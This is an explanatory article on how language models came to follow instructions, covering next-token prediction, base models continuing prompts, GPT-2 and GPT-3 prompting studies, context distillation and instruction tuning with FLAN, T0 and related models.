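# Instruction following in language models: from continuing text to obeying constraints

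## What a base model does with a prompt, and what following an instruction means

Instruction following is a language model's ability to carry out requests made in ordinary language, such as answering a question, translating a sentence or writing a recipe of a set length. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. The prompt is the text a user gives the model before it starts to write. A base model trained on thousands of recipes may still respond to a request for one by writing another request, because one request often follows another in its training data. The assistants people use in 2026 seldom do this, mostly because they receive further training after learning to predict text.

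### Next-token prediction

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most English words stay nearly whole because English makes up so much of the training data. Words in other languages break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12 words of a German title by Einstein. Given the tokens so far, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Once "all" is added to the text, a second pass gives "the" 0.77.

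Multiplying such numbers yields the probability of a whole passage. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to x_T, the chain rule of probability states:

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The product runs over all positions t, and each factor is the probability of one token given all the earlier ones. In the example, "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, as a continuation of the opening words. The rule is exact and requires no assumptions about language. Because of it, a network that only predicts one token at a time is also a model of entire documents. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as a distribution over strings.

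Training follows from the same formula. At each position in the training text, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss does not measure whether the text was useful to anybody, so a page of unanswered questions counts, token for token, as much as a page of answered ones. In the OpenAI paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

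To write text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and computes the next distribution from the longer text. (Some programs always take the most likely token instead, which is called greedy decoding.) Developers end each training document with a special end-of-sequence token, which the model learns to predict like any other, and generation stops when that token comes up. A base model therefore stops where a document of this sort would probably end, whether or not it has answered the user's question. It can also give a good answer and then continue straight into a second question. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three small rules by hand to push a base model toward answering, and one of them only raised the probability of the end-of-sequence token as the response grew longer.

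### A request as the start of a document

A human reader sees the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu in exactly three steps" as an instruction, meaning words in the prompt that say what the model should do. A base model predicts the next token, so it continues the prompt as the opening of some document. Some documents that open this way are lists of requests, such as exercise sheets or collections of sample questions, where a likely next line is "Give me a recipe for cheesecake in exactly four steps." Hewitt and colleagues make the same point with a shorter tiramisu request. In their account, training has to teach the model, among other things, that an instruction is "not a pattern to be continued", in their example with a request for cake.

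GPT-3, the base model OpenAI released in 2020, did this. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reprints an example in which the prompt asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and the output was "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that this happened because GPT-3 was completing a pattern as though the prompt were text on a random web page.

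A small calculation makes the reason more precise. Assume that every document belongs to some hidden kind, and that the kind shapes the words. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) sets out this picture, in which one first draws a hidden context for the document and then draws the tokens given that context. Its example is a sentence whose last few words would allow "three course menu" to follow, until one recalls that the scene takes place in a bar. The probability of the next token is then an average over kinds, which *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes as a sum. With τ for the kind of document:

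p(next token | text so far) = Σ_τ p(next token | text so far, τ) × p(τ | text so far)

The last factor is the weight of each kind of document, given the text so far. The same sum works for any event that might come next, such as the start of a recipe. Suppose only three kinds of document exist. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Kind of document | Weight after the request | Weight after the request and "Answer:" | Chance that a recipe comes next |
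|---|---|---|---|
| List of requests | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Forum thread | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Question-and-answer page | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

After the bare request, the chance of a recipe is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.24. Roughly one run in four produces a recipe, and the others produce more requests or forum chatter. If we add the word "Answer:" to the end of the prompt and keep the chances within each kind of document the same, the sum becomes 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. The network's parameters and its knowledge of mascarpone are the same in both cases. The chance of a recipe rises only because the added word is evidence about the kind of document.

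By Bayes' rule, the new weight of each kind of document is proportional to its old weight times the probability of "Answer:" at that point in such a document. To get from the middle of the table's left-hand weights to its right-hand ones, "Answer:" must be 45 times as likely to follow the request on a question-and-answer page as in a list of requests, and 27 times as likely as in a forum thread. Those ratios don't seem too high. Jurafsky and Martin explain in the same way why prompts that end in "A:" work. The training data contain many lists of frequently asked questions, so after "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin".

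The probability of each kind of document changes as the model writes, because its output becomes part of the text it is continuing. If the first token it samples is "Give", the document looks more like a list of requests, and another request becomes even more likely. If the first token opens a list of ingredients, probability shifts toward pages that contain recipes. The first few tokens can therefore strongly affect the rest of the output. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it can completely hide the split between requests and recipes. The model might produce another request on every run, even though a quarter of its probability lies on recipes.

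The formula describes what a good predictor outputs if documents come in kinds, but it doesn't specify how a network arrives at that output. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* calls the underlying idea a prominent theory of how models pick up a task from their prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) showed that such learning occurs when the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple generators of sequences driven by a state that the reader cannot see, though web text is much messier than that.

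Hewitt and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, with the same model after training on about a thousand instructions with answers. Both models decoded greedily, and another language model judged which response was better. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons, where equal quality would have given 50%. This score is not the real-world counterpart of the invented 0.24, because it does not separate failing to answer from answering badly. It does show a wide gap for a 2023 model, even though the prompt carried tags that marked the request as the user's and the space after it as the assistant's.

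### Three things a model must get right

Besides answering the tiramisu prompt rather than continuing it, the model must meet its constraint, a condition on the answer. "In exactly three steps" is a verifiable constraint because a short program can count the steps. Suppose, to use another made-up number, that half of the recipes the model writes after this prompt have three steps. Then the chance of getting a recipe that does what the user asked is 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41. Adding "Answer:" to the prompt does not make a recipe more likely to have three steps.

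Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, contrasts two other prompts. After "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:" a base model may well write "Paris", because the prompt resembles a common pattern of text. If the user asks for a JSON object (a standard data format) with one field, an exact key and no other text, the model must satisfy several conditions at once. Pretraining text may include examples of each condition, but pretraining has no specific penalty for ignoring one. Raschka describes this as a difference between capability and response policy. In his account, a model learns most of its language and facts through prediction, and later training changes which of them it uses to respond to a user.

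The remaining requirement applies when the prompt contains supplied text, meaning words that the model should work on rather than obey. In the prompt "Translate into French: Give me a recipe for tiramisu in exactly three steps," the tiramisu sentence, which was the instruction earlier, is now the text to translate. The right output is that one sentence in French. A model that returns a three-step recipe is wrong, even though it meets the constraint on steps, because it obeyed the supplied text instead of translating it. Jurafsky and Martin give a second early failure, in which the prompt was "Translate to French: The small dog" and the output was "The small dog crossed the road." Here the model ignored the instruction and continued the supplied text as if it were the beginning of a story.

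The chain rule does not distinguish between these roles, because every factor in the product conditions on all earlier tokens in the same way, regardless of who wrote them or why. A base model can still pick up cues such as a colon or quotation marks, as it picks up "Answer:", but a user could type any plain-text mark inside the supplied text too. Developers later added marks that users could not type through chat templates, fixed layouts with special tokens that show who is speaking. Loss masking is a separate technique that leaves the text unchanged and only excludes chosen tokens, usually the instruction, from the training objective.

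A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. It may answer the tiramisu request at once, but in five steps. It may keep to every limit on length and layout, then carry out a command in an article it was supposed to summarise. A base model that meets each request with another request will never obey a command in supplied text, but it will not obey the user either. Ouyang and colleagues had two of these tasks graded separately. The people they hired marked whether a response failed to follow the correct instruction, and also whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs.

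A response can follow an instruction and still be bad. A tiramisu recipe in exactly three steps that leaves out the coffee follows the instruction, but it is a poor recipe. Raschka therefore advises testing factual accuracy and adherence to instructions separately. It can also be unclear what counts as answering. If the next post in the forum thread asks "Why three?", it responds to the request without fulfilling it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that responses lie on a spectrum with no single boundary, so they compared models head to head instead of sorting responses into those that follow instructions and those that do not.

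### The stages of training

Adding "Answer:" to every request is a workaround. To get a recipe without it, a developer has to change the model's parameters. Developers now do this in stages, though the divisions vary slightly among developers and researchers. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large and varied collection of text, and produces the base model. Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training and uses more selected data, often including code, mathematics and instructions with answers, mixed with general text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found no standard definition of this stage. Post-training covers everything after that and aims to make the model useful and well behaved. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example answers, and is called instruction tuning when the examples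 are pairs of instruction and answer. Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each answer and training pushes the model toward higher scores. These stages overlap. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes midtraining as a bridge, and a midtrained model may have seen many instructions with answers before post-training begins.

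## 2019 to 2021: GPT-2 and GPT-3 continue the prompt

### Tasks written as documents

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, and got it to summarise news articles without training it for that. The researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. People on the internet write this abbreviation, short for "too long; didn't read", just before a short version of a long post. The prompt contained no instruction, only the article and a cue that worked as "Answer:" did with the tiramisu request.

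The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), reports how the model performed on summarisation, translation, reading comprehension and question answering without being trained on those tasks. Some results were poor. GPT-2 scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). That paper introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and compared three ways of prompting it. A zero-shot prompt describes the task in words and then gives the new case. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example. A few-shot prompt holds as many solved examples as fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can read at once, usually between 10 and 100. GPT-3's parameters stay the same in all three methods.

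| Task for GPT-3 | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove random symbols from a word (% correct) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Translate French into English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Supply the last word of a passage (% correct) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Restore a word spelled backwards (% correct) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

(BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with translations that people wrote.)

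In the first task, GPT-3 had to turn strings such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". It succeeded for about one word in twelve when given only a description of the task, and for two in three after seeing examples. One reason is that a description leaves the form of the answer open. Brown and colleagues point out that even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres may not know what the table should contain. The problem is worse in the last-word task, where the right answer is always one word that ends the sentence. A model that predicts text has no information about this requirement, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. The researchers had used a filter to ban such words for GPT-2, but for GPT-3 they replaced the missing word with a blank and first showed the model several examples with the blank filled in.

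The other reason follows from the sum over kinds of document. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds are 1 to 4 that a prompt belongs to a translation exercise, and that a solved example is ten times as likely in such an exercise as in any other document. One example raises the odds to 10 to 4. If each example counts as separate evidence, three raise them to 250 to 1. A description is usually weaker evidence, because few web pages state a task in full and then carry it out on the next line, whereas vocabulary lists and exercise sheets repeat the same operation many times.

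Examples didn't always help, though. GPT-3 did worse on the last-word task with one example than with none, perhaps because, as the paper suggests, the model needs several to pick up the pattern. It also could not reverse the letters of a word, no matter how many examples it was given, possibly because its tokens are chunks of letters that it would first have to take apart.

Brown and colleagues also tried to get GPT-3 to write news articles. When they gave it a plausible first sentence, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and produced replies. Putting three complete articles at the top of the prompt fixed this. GPT-3 had presumably learned what a news article is in training, not from those three examples. It is less clear whether it had learned the symbol task in training, since such puzzles are rare on the web. Brown and colleagues leave open how far GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt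 and how far it only recognises one from training, and they suspect that the answer differs between tasks.

### The Turking Test

Examples help base models a lot, but *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) examined how well a model does with the instruction alone. It used written instructions like those given to turkers, who do small paid jobs on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. Efrat and Levy had applied for access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and were still waiting, so they tested GPT-2.

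The three hardest tasks copied the work that Mechanical Turk workers did to build well-known datasets. For SNLI, workers read the caption of a photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For SQuAD, they read a Wikipedia paragraph and wrote questions that could be answered with a passage from it. For NewsQA, they read the highlights of a news story and wrote questions about them or about the story. The SNLI and NewsQA instructions included a worked example, but the SQuAD instructions did not. In the next two tasks, which were shorter, the model had to list all the nouns in a sentence or only those that met a condition, such as plural nouns that start with a vowel. In the two simplest tasks, it had to write the nth word or the nth character of a sentence.

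Efrat and Levy tested GPT-2 leniently. Before the test, they reworded each instruction and kept the version on which GPT-2 did best. If the output began with a valid answer, they ignored whatever came after it, because GPT-2 rarely produced the end-of-sequence token. They also allowed an introduction such as "Here are the nouns of the sentence:" before the answer. They ran both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, which draws at random from only the most likely tokens, and reported the better result for each task. They accepted the SNLI sentences in any order and without labels. For SQuAD, they accepted three questions, although the original instruction encouraged five with answers. They used captions, paragraphs and highlights that human workers had found easy.

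| Task | Outputs that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| SNLI: three sentences about a caption | 0.4% |
| SQuAD: questions about a paragraph | 0.2% |
| NewsQA: questions about news highlights | 4.2% |
| List all the nouns | 9.0% |
| List the nouns that meet a condition | 3.5% |
| Write the nth word | 2.0% |
| Write the nth character | 1.3% |

Each dataset task had 500 outputs, so the first three rows represent two, one and 21 successes. A program that always writes "the" would get 6.4% on the nth word, and one that always writes "e" would get 13.8% on the nth character, so GPT-2 did worse than a fixed reply on both. Efrat and Levy also checked whether an output would have been right for some other caption, paragraph or story. In samples of 50 outputs, GPT-2 passed this very lenient test 12% of the time on SNLI, 6% on SQuAD and 22% on NewsQA.

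The error analysis is more informative than the scores. Efrat and Levy read 150 outputs for each dataset task and sorted the common mistakes. In 24% of NewsQA outputs and 17% of SNLI outputs, GPT-2 continued the supplied text. Given highlights about an app for dissecting a virtual body, it wrote more highlights instead of questions, including one saying that scientists thought such apps offered a new way to study anatomy. This happened more often when the supplied text was short, and in only 3% of SQuAD outputs, where the text was a whole paragraph. In 19% of SNLI outputs, the model continued the instruction instead. After a caption about a man playing a video game, it wrote another guideline for the worker, about checking what the dog in the caption was doing, followed by an example. The caption didn't mention a dog, but the worked example in the instruction did.

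GPT-2 also produced outputs of the right kind that broke the stated limits. The NewsQA instruction forbids questions that begin with "why" and most that begin with "how", since their answers are long, but 49% of outputs contained at least one. In 38% of SQuAD outputs, every question was either unrelated to the paragraph or so general that it would suit any paragraph, such as whether the passage was interesting. On the nth-word and nth-character tasks, 46% and 59% of outputs, respectively, repeated the sentence or the whole prompt. GPT-2 fails all three requirements from the tiramisu example, since it continues the request, misses constraints, and works on a sample caption in the instruction instead of the intended one.

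### Whether a base model attempts an answer

Efrat and Levy took the repetitions as a sign that GPT-2 fails to understand even trivial instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to this kind of inference. They write about tests of reasoning, but their argument also applies to the Turking Test. Training optimises a base model to produce likely text, and a wrong answer is often likely text. A good textbook may print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake. A base model that has learned from such books can continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. A grader who stops reading after "C" would record a mistake that the model, in a sense, never made. A wrong output from a base model therefore need not reveal a lack of ability, because the output is not an attempt to answer.

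Chan and colleagues support this with an experiment on 13 base models, using 7,600 prompts of each of two forms. One prompt of the first form read "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and most models usually continued with "Sam made dinner," which is a valid conclusion. In the second form, the middle sentence was "Sam made dinner." Most models then usually wrote "Ann had lunch," which does not follow, since Sam may cook for other reasons. A simple habit of writing the name that has appeared only once, then copying the words that followed it, accounts for both results. A poor reasoner who was trying hard might write the same sentences, but this supports the objection, because we can't distinguish the two from the outputs alone.

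Even if the objection holds, the test shows how often an instruction led GPT-2 to produce the requested text, since that count doesn't depend on whether GPT-2 was attempting the task. But the 2% result on the nth-word task would not show that GPT-2 was unable to find the fourth word of a sentence, or whether it "understood" the instruction. The error analysis would be even more useful, because a study of continuation needs a record of what the model wrote instead of an answer.

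Efrat and Levy ended their dataset instructions with lines such as "Write questions about them:", which ought to make questions a likely continuation. Accuracy on all three dataset tasks was 0% without such lines and at most 4.2% with them. The GPT-3 results suggest that low scores reflect both a lack of ability and the lack of a clear cue, in proportions that vary by task. Nothing helped on reversed words, but on the symbol task examples raised the score eightfold with the same parameters, so the low zero-shot score there understated what the network could do.

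The objection also applies when the model succeeds. A correct translation by GPT-3 is also a likely continuation, and is no more an attempt than GPT-2's extra highlights were. Chan and colleagues do accept that instruction data in pretraining text has made the distinction between newer base models and trained assistants less clear.

### Prompts with one likely continuation

A base model continues documents, so users who wanted an answer could write a document in which the answer would come next. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) applies this idea to GPT-3. Its first example is a prompt consisting of "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. Most often, when the prompt fails, the model writes another French sentence. A line break after the French makes a translation more likely, but the model could still treat the next line as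 part of the passage to translate. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" rules out some of these continuations, and putting the sentence in quotation marks rules out more. Reynolds and McDonell argue that a good prompt must fit the continuation the user wants and be inconsistent with the ones the user doesn't want.

Their most reliable formats do this through layout. The "simple colon" prompt puts the French sentence after the label "French:" and leaves the label "English:" blank on the next line. Like the "TL;DR:" prompt, it contains no instruction. The "master translator" prompt tells a short story in which someone provides a French phrase and "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English", followed by a colon. The web contains bad translations as well as good ones, and the word "flawlessly" makes a bad one less likely to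 come next.

Reynolds and McDonell compared these formats on a standard set of French sentences, using a version of GPT-3 that they believed had 13 billion parameters. In their rerun, the format from the GPT-3 paper scored 18.7 BLEU with no examples and 27.9 with ten. Without examples, the simple colon prompt scored 33.3 and the master translator prompt scored 32.9. Adding one example lowered the simple colon prompt's score to 27.6, because GPT-3 treated the example as part of the same story and included some of its content in the translation. With ten examples, the score rose to 33.4.

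They conclude that examples mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned. This is plausible for translation, since ten sentences are too few to learn French from. They also noticed that when the original zero-shot prompt failed, GPT-3 had often written more French or a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in, instead of translating. They suspected that excluding these cases would shrink or close the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores, but did not test this. Their evidence covers one task and two model sizes. The GPT-3 paper also reports a score of 38.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, a condition they could not rerun, and this is higher than any score they obtained. Examples may therefore add something that a well-designed layout does not.

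Some requests have no obvious document format. Reynolds and McDonell consider a user who wants thorough, simple explanations and wants their mistakes pointed out. If the prompt lists these wishes, GPT-3 may well produce a comic dialogue in which one speaker is always wrong and the other loses patience. They recommend writing the prompt as a conversation between a student and a teacher, because teachers who behave in the desired way are familiar to readers and common in the model's training text. The user must still invent a new document for each kind of task.

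### A sample conversation before the request

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic, an AI company founded that year, put the same document before every request. Two of them wrote the document, which contains 14 conversations, totaling 4,600 words, between a person and an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. The user's request begins a fifteenth conversation, so the likely continuation is whatever this assistant would write next. The format also marks where the reply ends. After the reply, the transcript would go on with the label "Human:" and the person's next message, so the program cuts the text off when the model writes that label.

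The invented assistant never refuses a dangerous request in the 14 conversations, but the models still often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because a polite and helpful character would. The effect of the conversations depended on model size, as it did for few-shot prompts. On two sets of programming problems, which were given to models trained further on code, the conversations made small models worse and improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. When people compared replies, a prompt with a single conversation seemed to do worse than the full 14. Askell and colleagues left models without any prompt out of these comparisons because they would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue or stop at the right place, so the human ratings don't show how much the conversations improved replies over having no prompt. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) later used a related method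 on the base version of Llama-2, with example answers chosen to suit each request.

Even at one token per word, the 14 conversations filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens the models could read at a time, and the computer had to process them again for each request unless the developer took steps to avoid it. Training the model on the conversations would free that space, but it has a different effect from putting them in the prompt. The paper gives the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its prompt, a model gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. Training on the list only teaches the model that such lists are common, and it does not start with 64 when the prompt is empty.

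Askell and colleagues therefore trained a new copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original behaves with it. They call this context distillation. Let C be the 14 conversations and X a text from a large collection, such as the pretraining data. The training minimises

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, which stays fixed and reads C before X, and p_θ is the copy, which reads X alone. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two distributions p and q, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all outcomes, and it is zero only if they are identical. Suppose that after a request, the original model with the conversations assigns probability 0.9 to an answer and 0.1 to another request, while the copy assigns them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7),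 or about 0.79 with natural logarithms. Training reduces it by moving the copy's probabilities toward 0.9 and 0.1. In practice the outcomes are tokens, and the copy learns from the full set of probabilities at each position, not just from the token that came next in the text.

The copy performed about as well as the model with the full prompt on many of the paper's tests, including one for toxic language. People who chatted with both preferred the model with the full prompt about 53% of the time, which the paper treats as weak evidence that the copy is slightly worse. The copy's advantage over a model simply trained on the conversations became much smaller when the researchers put a short prompt back in front of each model.

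Context distillation is post-training, since it changes the parameters, but its only source of good behaviour is the base model's prediction of how the assistant in 14 conversations would continue. Askell and colleagues recognised that a model imitating a helpful assistant may imply that it can book a flight, because helpful people in its training data can.

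## 2021 to 2022: training on many tasks written as instructions

### Turning a dataset into instructions

Askell and colleagues had to invent their examples of good answers. Researchers had already spent years building much larger labelled datasets, in which people had matched each input with a correct output. In 2021 several groups each rewrote dozens of these datasets as instructions with answers, trained a single model on the mixture, and tested it on kinds of task left out of the training. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, called the method instruction tuning and named their model, built at Google, FLAN.

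RTE is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text follows from another. Its first training item has the premise "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet", the hypothesis "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" and a label meaning that the hypothesis does not follow. The two sentences alone don't specify a task, so a template turns them into a question. One template from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) is "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" A program fills the two slots and turns the label into the word "no", which produces an instruction with an answer. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of "no" after that question.

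Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets, and a program picked one at random for each item. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so that a dataset for judging whether a film review is positive also produced requests to write a review. They used at most 30,000 items from each dataset to keep the largest ones from dominating. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, they added the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers, because a model could otherwise spread its probability over many ways of saying yes. The training took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining.

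To test the model on new types of task, Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and left the whole cluster being tested out of training. Leaving out a single dataset would not have been enough, because a second translation dataset is hardly a new task for a model already trained on translation. When they tested natural language inference, they also left out the paraphrase datasets because the two tasks are so similar. Each tested cluster required its own training run, so FLAN is a family of models.

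### Results on unseen tasks

A few months earlier, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, had started from the guidelines that researchers write for crowd workers, as the Turking Test did. They split each guideline into single steps and sorted the text into fields, such as a definition, things to avoid, and correct and incorrect examples. They called the resulting 61 tasks Natural Instructions. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, extended the collection to 1,616 tasks with the help of 88 contributors and trained the model Tk-Instruct on part of it. Sanh and colleagues asked volunteers for prompts in many styles and used them to train T0.

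Several of these results use ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the output and a reference answer.

| Model | Base model and parameters | Training tasks | Left out for testing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART on Natural Instructions | BART-base, 140 million | 49 tasks | 12 tasks, two from each of six categories | ROUGE-L 32, against 13 when trained without instructions |
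| FLAN | LaMDA-PT, 137 billion | 62 datasets, minus those left out | One cluster at a time | Beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets |
| T0 | T5, 11 billion | 39 datasets | Four types of task | Matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets |
| Tk-Instruct | T5, 11 billion | 757 tasks | 119 English tasks | ROUGE-L 62, against 45 for GPT-3 |

Google later applied the method on a larger scale. According to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, it created Flan-PaLM by training PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on 1,836 tasks. The training data reused T0's tasks and Super-NaturalInstructions, and added examples whose answers include written reasoning. The catalogue gives an average improvement of 9.4% across tasks.

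How BART compares with GPT-3 depends on whether the instructions include incorrect examples, which are meant to show what to avoid. With the full instructions, BART scored 32 and GPT-3 only 24, although GPT-3 is more than a thousand times larger. When Mishra and colleagues removed the incorrect examples, GPT-3 rose to 44 and BART to 35, so these examples had apparently been lowering GPT-3's score. Both models were still well short of the 66 that BART reached when trained separately on each task.

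FLAN's 20 wins out of 25 were measured with the template that did best on a separate set of items. It beat zero-shot GPT-3 in all six translation tests but lost most of them to few-shot GPT-3. Instruction tuning helped little on tasks already written as text to continue. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that tested commonsense reasoning or working out what a pronoun refers to, most of them phrased as unfinished sentences. T0 had the same weakness. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, Sanh and colleagues raised T0's accuracy from 34% to 58% by deleting the instruction.

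T0's results also depend on lenient scoring. Its developers computed the probability of each permitted answer and counted the most probable one as T0's choice, which doesn't test whether T0 would have written any of those answers. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) let T0 write freely on classification tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. 65% of its outputs were permitted labels, and 34% of all outputs were correct. When they restricted T0 to the permitted labels, its accuracy rose to 51%. So a model can assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones while still assigning much of its probability to text that isn't an answer.

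The errors did change in kind, though. GPT-2 had often continued the supplied text instead of writing questions about it. Mishra and colleagues classed 47% of BART's errors on a similar question-writing task as vague or nonsensical questions, and only 3% as copies of the given fact. Given the fact that graduations are used to measure the volume of substances, BART wrote the bad question "How many substances are there in volume?"

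### What FLAN's gains depended on

Wei and colleagues ran three ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a method to measure its contribution. In the first, they held out natural language inference, commonsense reasoning and factual questions, and trained on between one and seven of the remaining task clusters. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, which added almost nothing. The score had not levelled off at seven clusters. They always added clusters in the same order, so the experiment cannot show which ones matter most.

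Wang and colleagues found the same trend with far more tasks. Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised the score by a roughly constant amount, while going beyond 64 examples per task had little effect. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. A T5 model with 770 million parameters trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 128 tasks.

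The next ablation removed the instructions. One version of the model was trained only on inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court." Another was trained with the names of the task and the dataset before each input. Both did much worse than FLAN on held-out tasks. The first model's low score may partly reflect unfamiliar prompts, because it was given instructions only in the test. This explanation is weaker for the second model, because Wei and colleagues tested it with names, as in training, as well as with instructions.

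Finally, they varied the model's size. Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity and left little for learning to follow instructions in general.

Later experiments don't support a general limit of this kind. T0's developers found gains with only 3 billion parameters. They suggest that their results differed from FLAN's because T5 had first learned to fill gaps in text, which may be a better start than predicting the next token, and because their prompts were more varied. In one prompt, an administrator of the website Quora asks whether two questions can be merged. T5's pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Kung and Peng also found a large gain with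 LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta that predicts the next token. Instruction tuning raised its accuracy on unseen classification tasks from 4% to 59%.

Scoring may explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues note that the FLAN and T0 papers both scored classification by ranking the permitted answers. This method doesn't penalize a base model for tending to continue the prompt instead of answering it. When the model has to write the answer, as LLaMA-7B did, that tendency can bring its score close to zero, which makes tuning look far more useful.

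### Whether the instructions caused the gains

A model could improve on unseen tasks without making much use of the instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, using more than 30 templates for natural language inference. Some templates described the task properly, some asked for a different task, and others put an irrelevant sentence or nothing between the premise and the hypothesis. A person who understood the instructions should do much worse with the wrong ones.

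Without being given any examples, T0++, a version of T0 trained on 55 datasets, scored 78% on RTE both when the prompt asked "Are we justified in saying" that the hypothesis holds and when it asked "Is that grammatically correct?" Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that answered the second question would always say yes and score 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when a remark about the annoying inflections of Middle English replaced the instruction.

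Results averaged over many templates are more favorable to instruction tuning. T0++ was the only model in the study that did significantly better with proper templates than with every other category. The 11-billion-parameter T0, trained on fewer datasets, did not do significantly better with proper templates than with mildly misleading ones, such as a question about paraphrase. Training on more tasks may have made the model more sensitive to what an instruction means. The high scores with absurd prompts could come from the rest of the prompt. T0++ had been trained to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and a pair of similar sentences followed by a yes-or-no answer may have been enough to suggest a comparison.

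Webson and Pavlick also trained models on between 4 and 256 examples with each template. Irrelevant templates worked as well as proper ones, but the choice of answer words affected accuracy a lot. With 32 examples, ALBERT, a small model, had a median accuracy 22 points lower when "no" meant that the hypothesis followed and "yes" meant that it did not.

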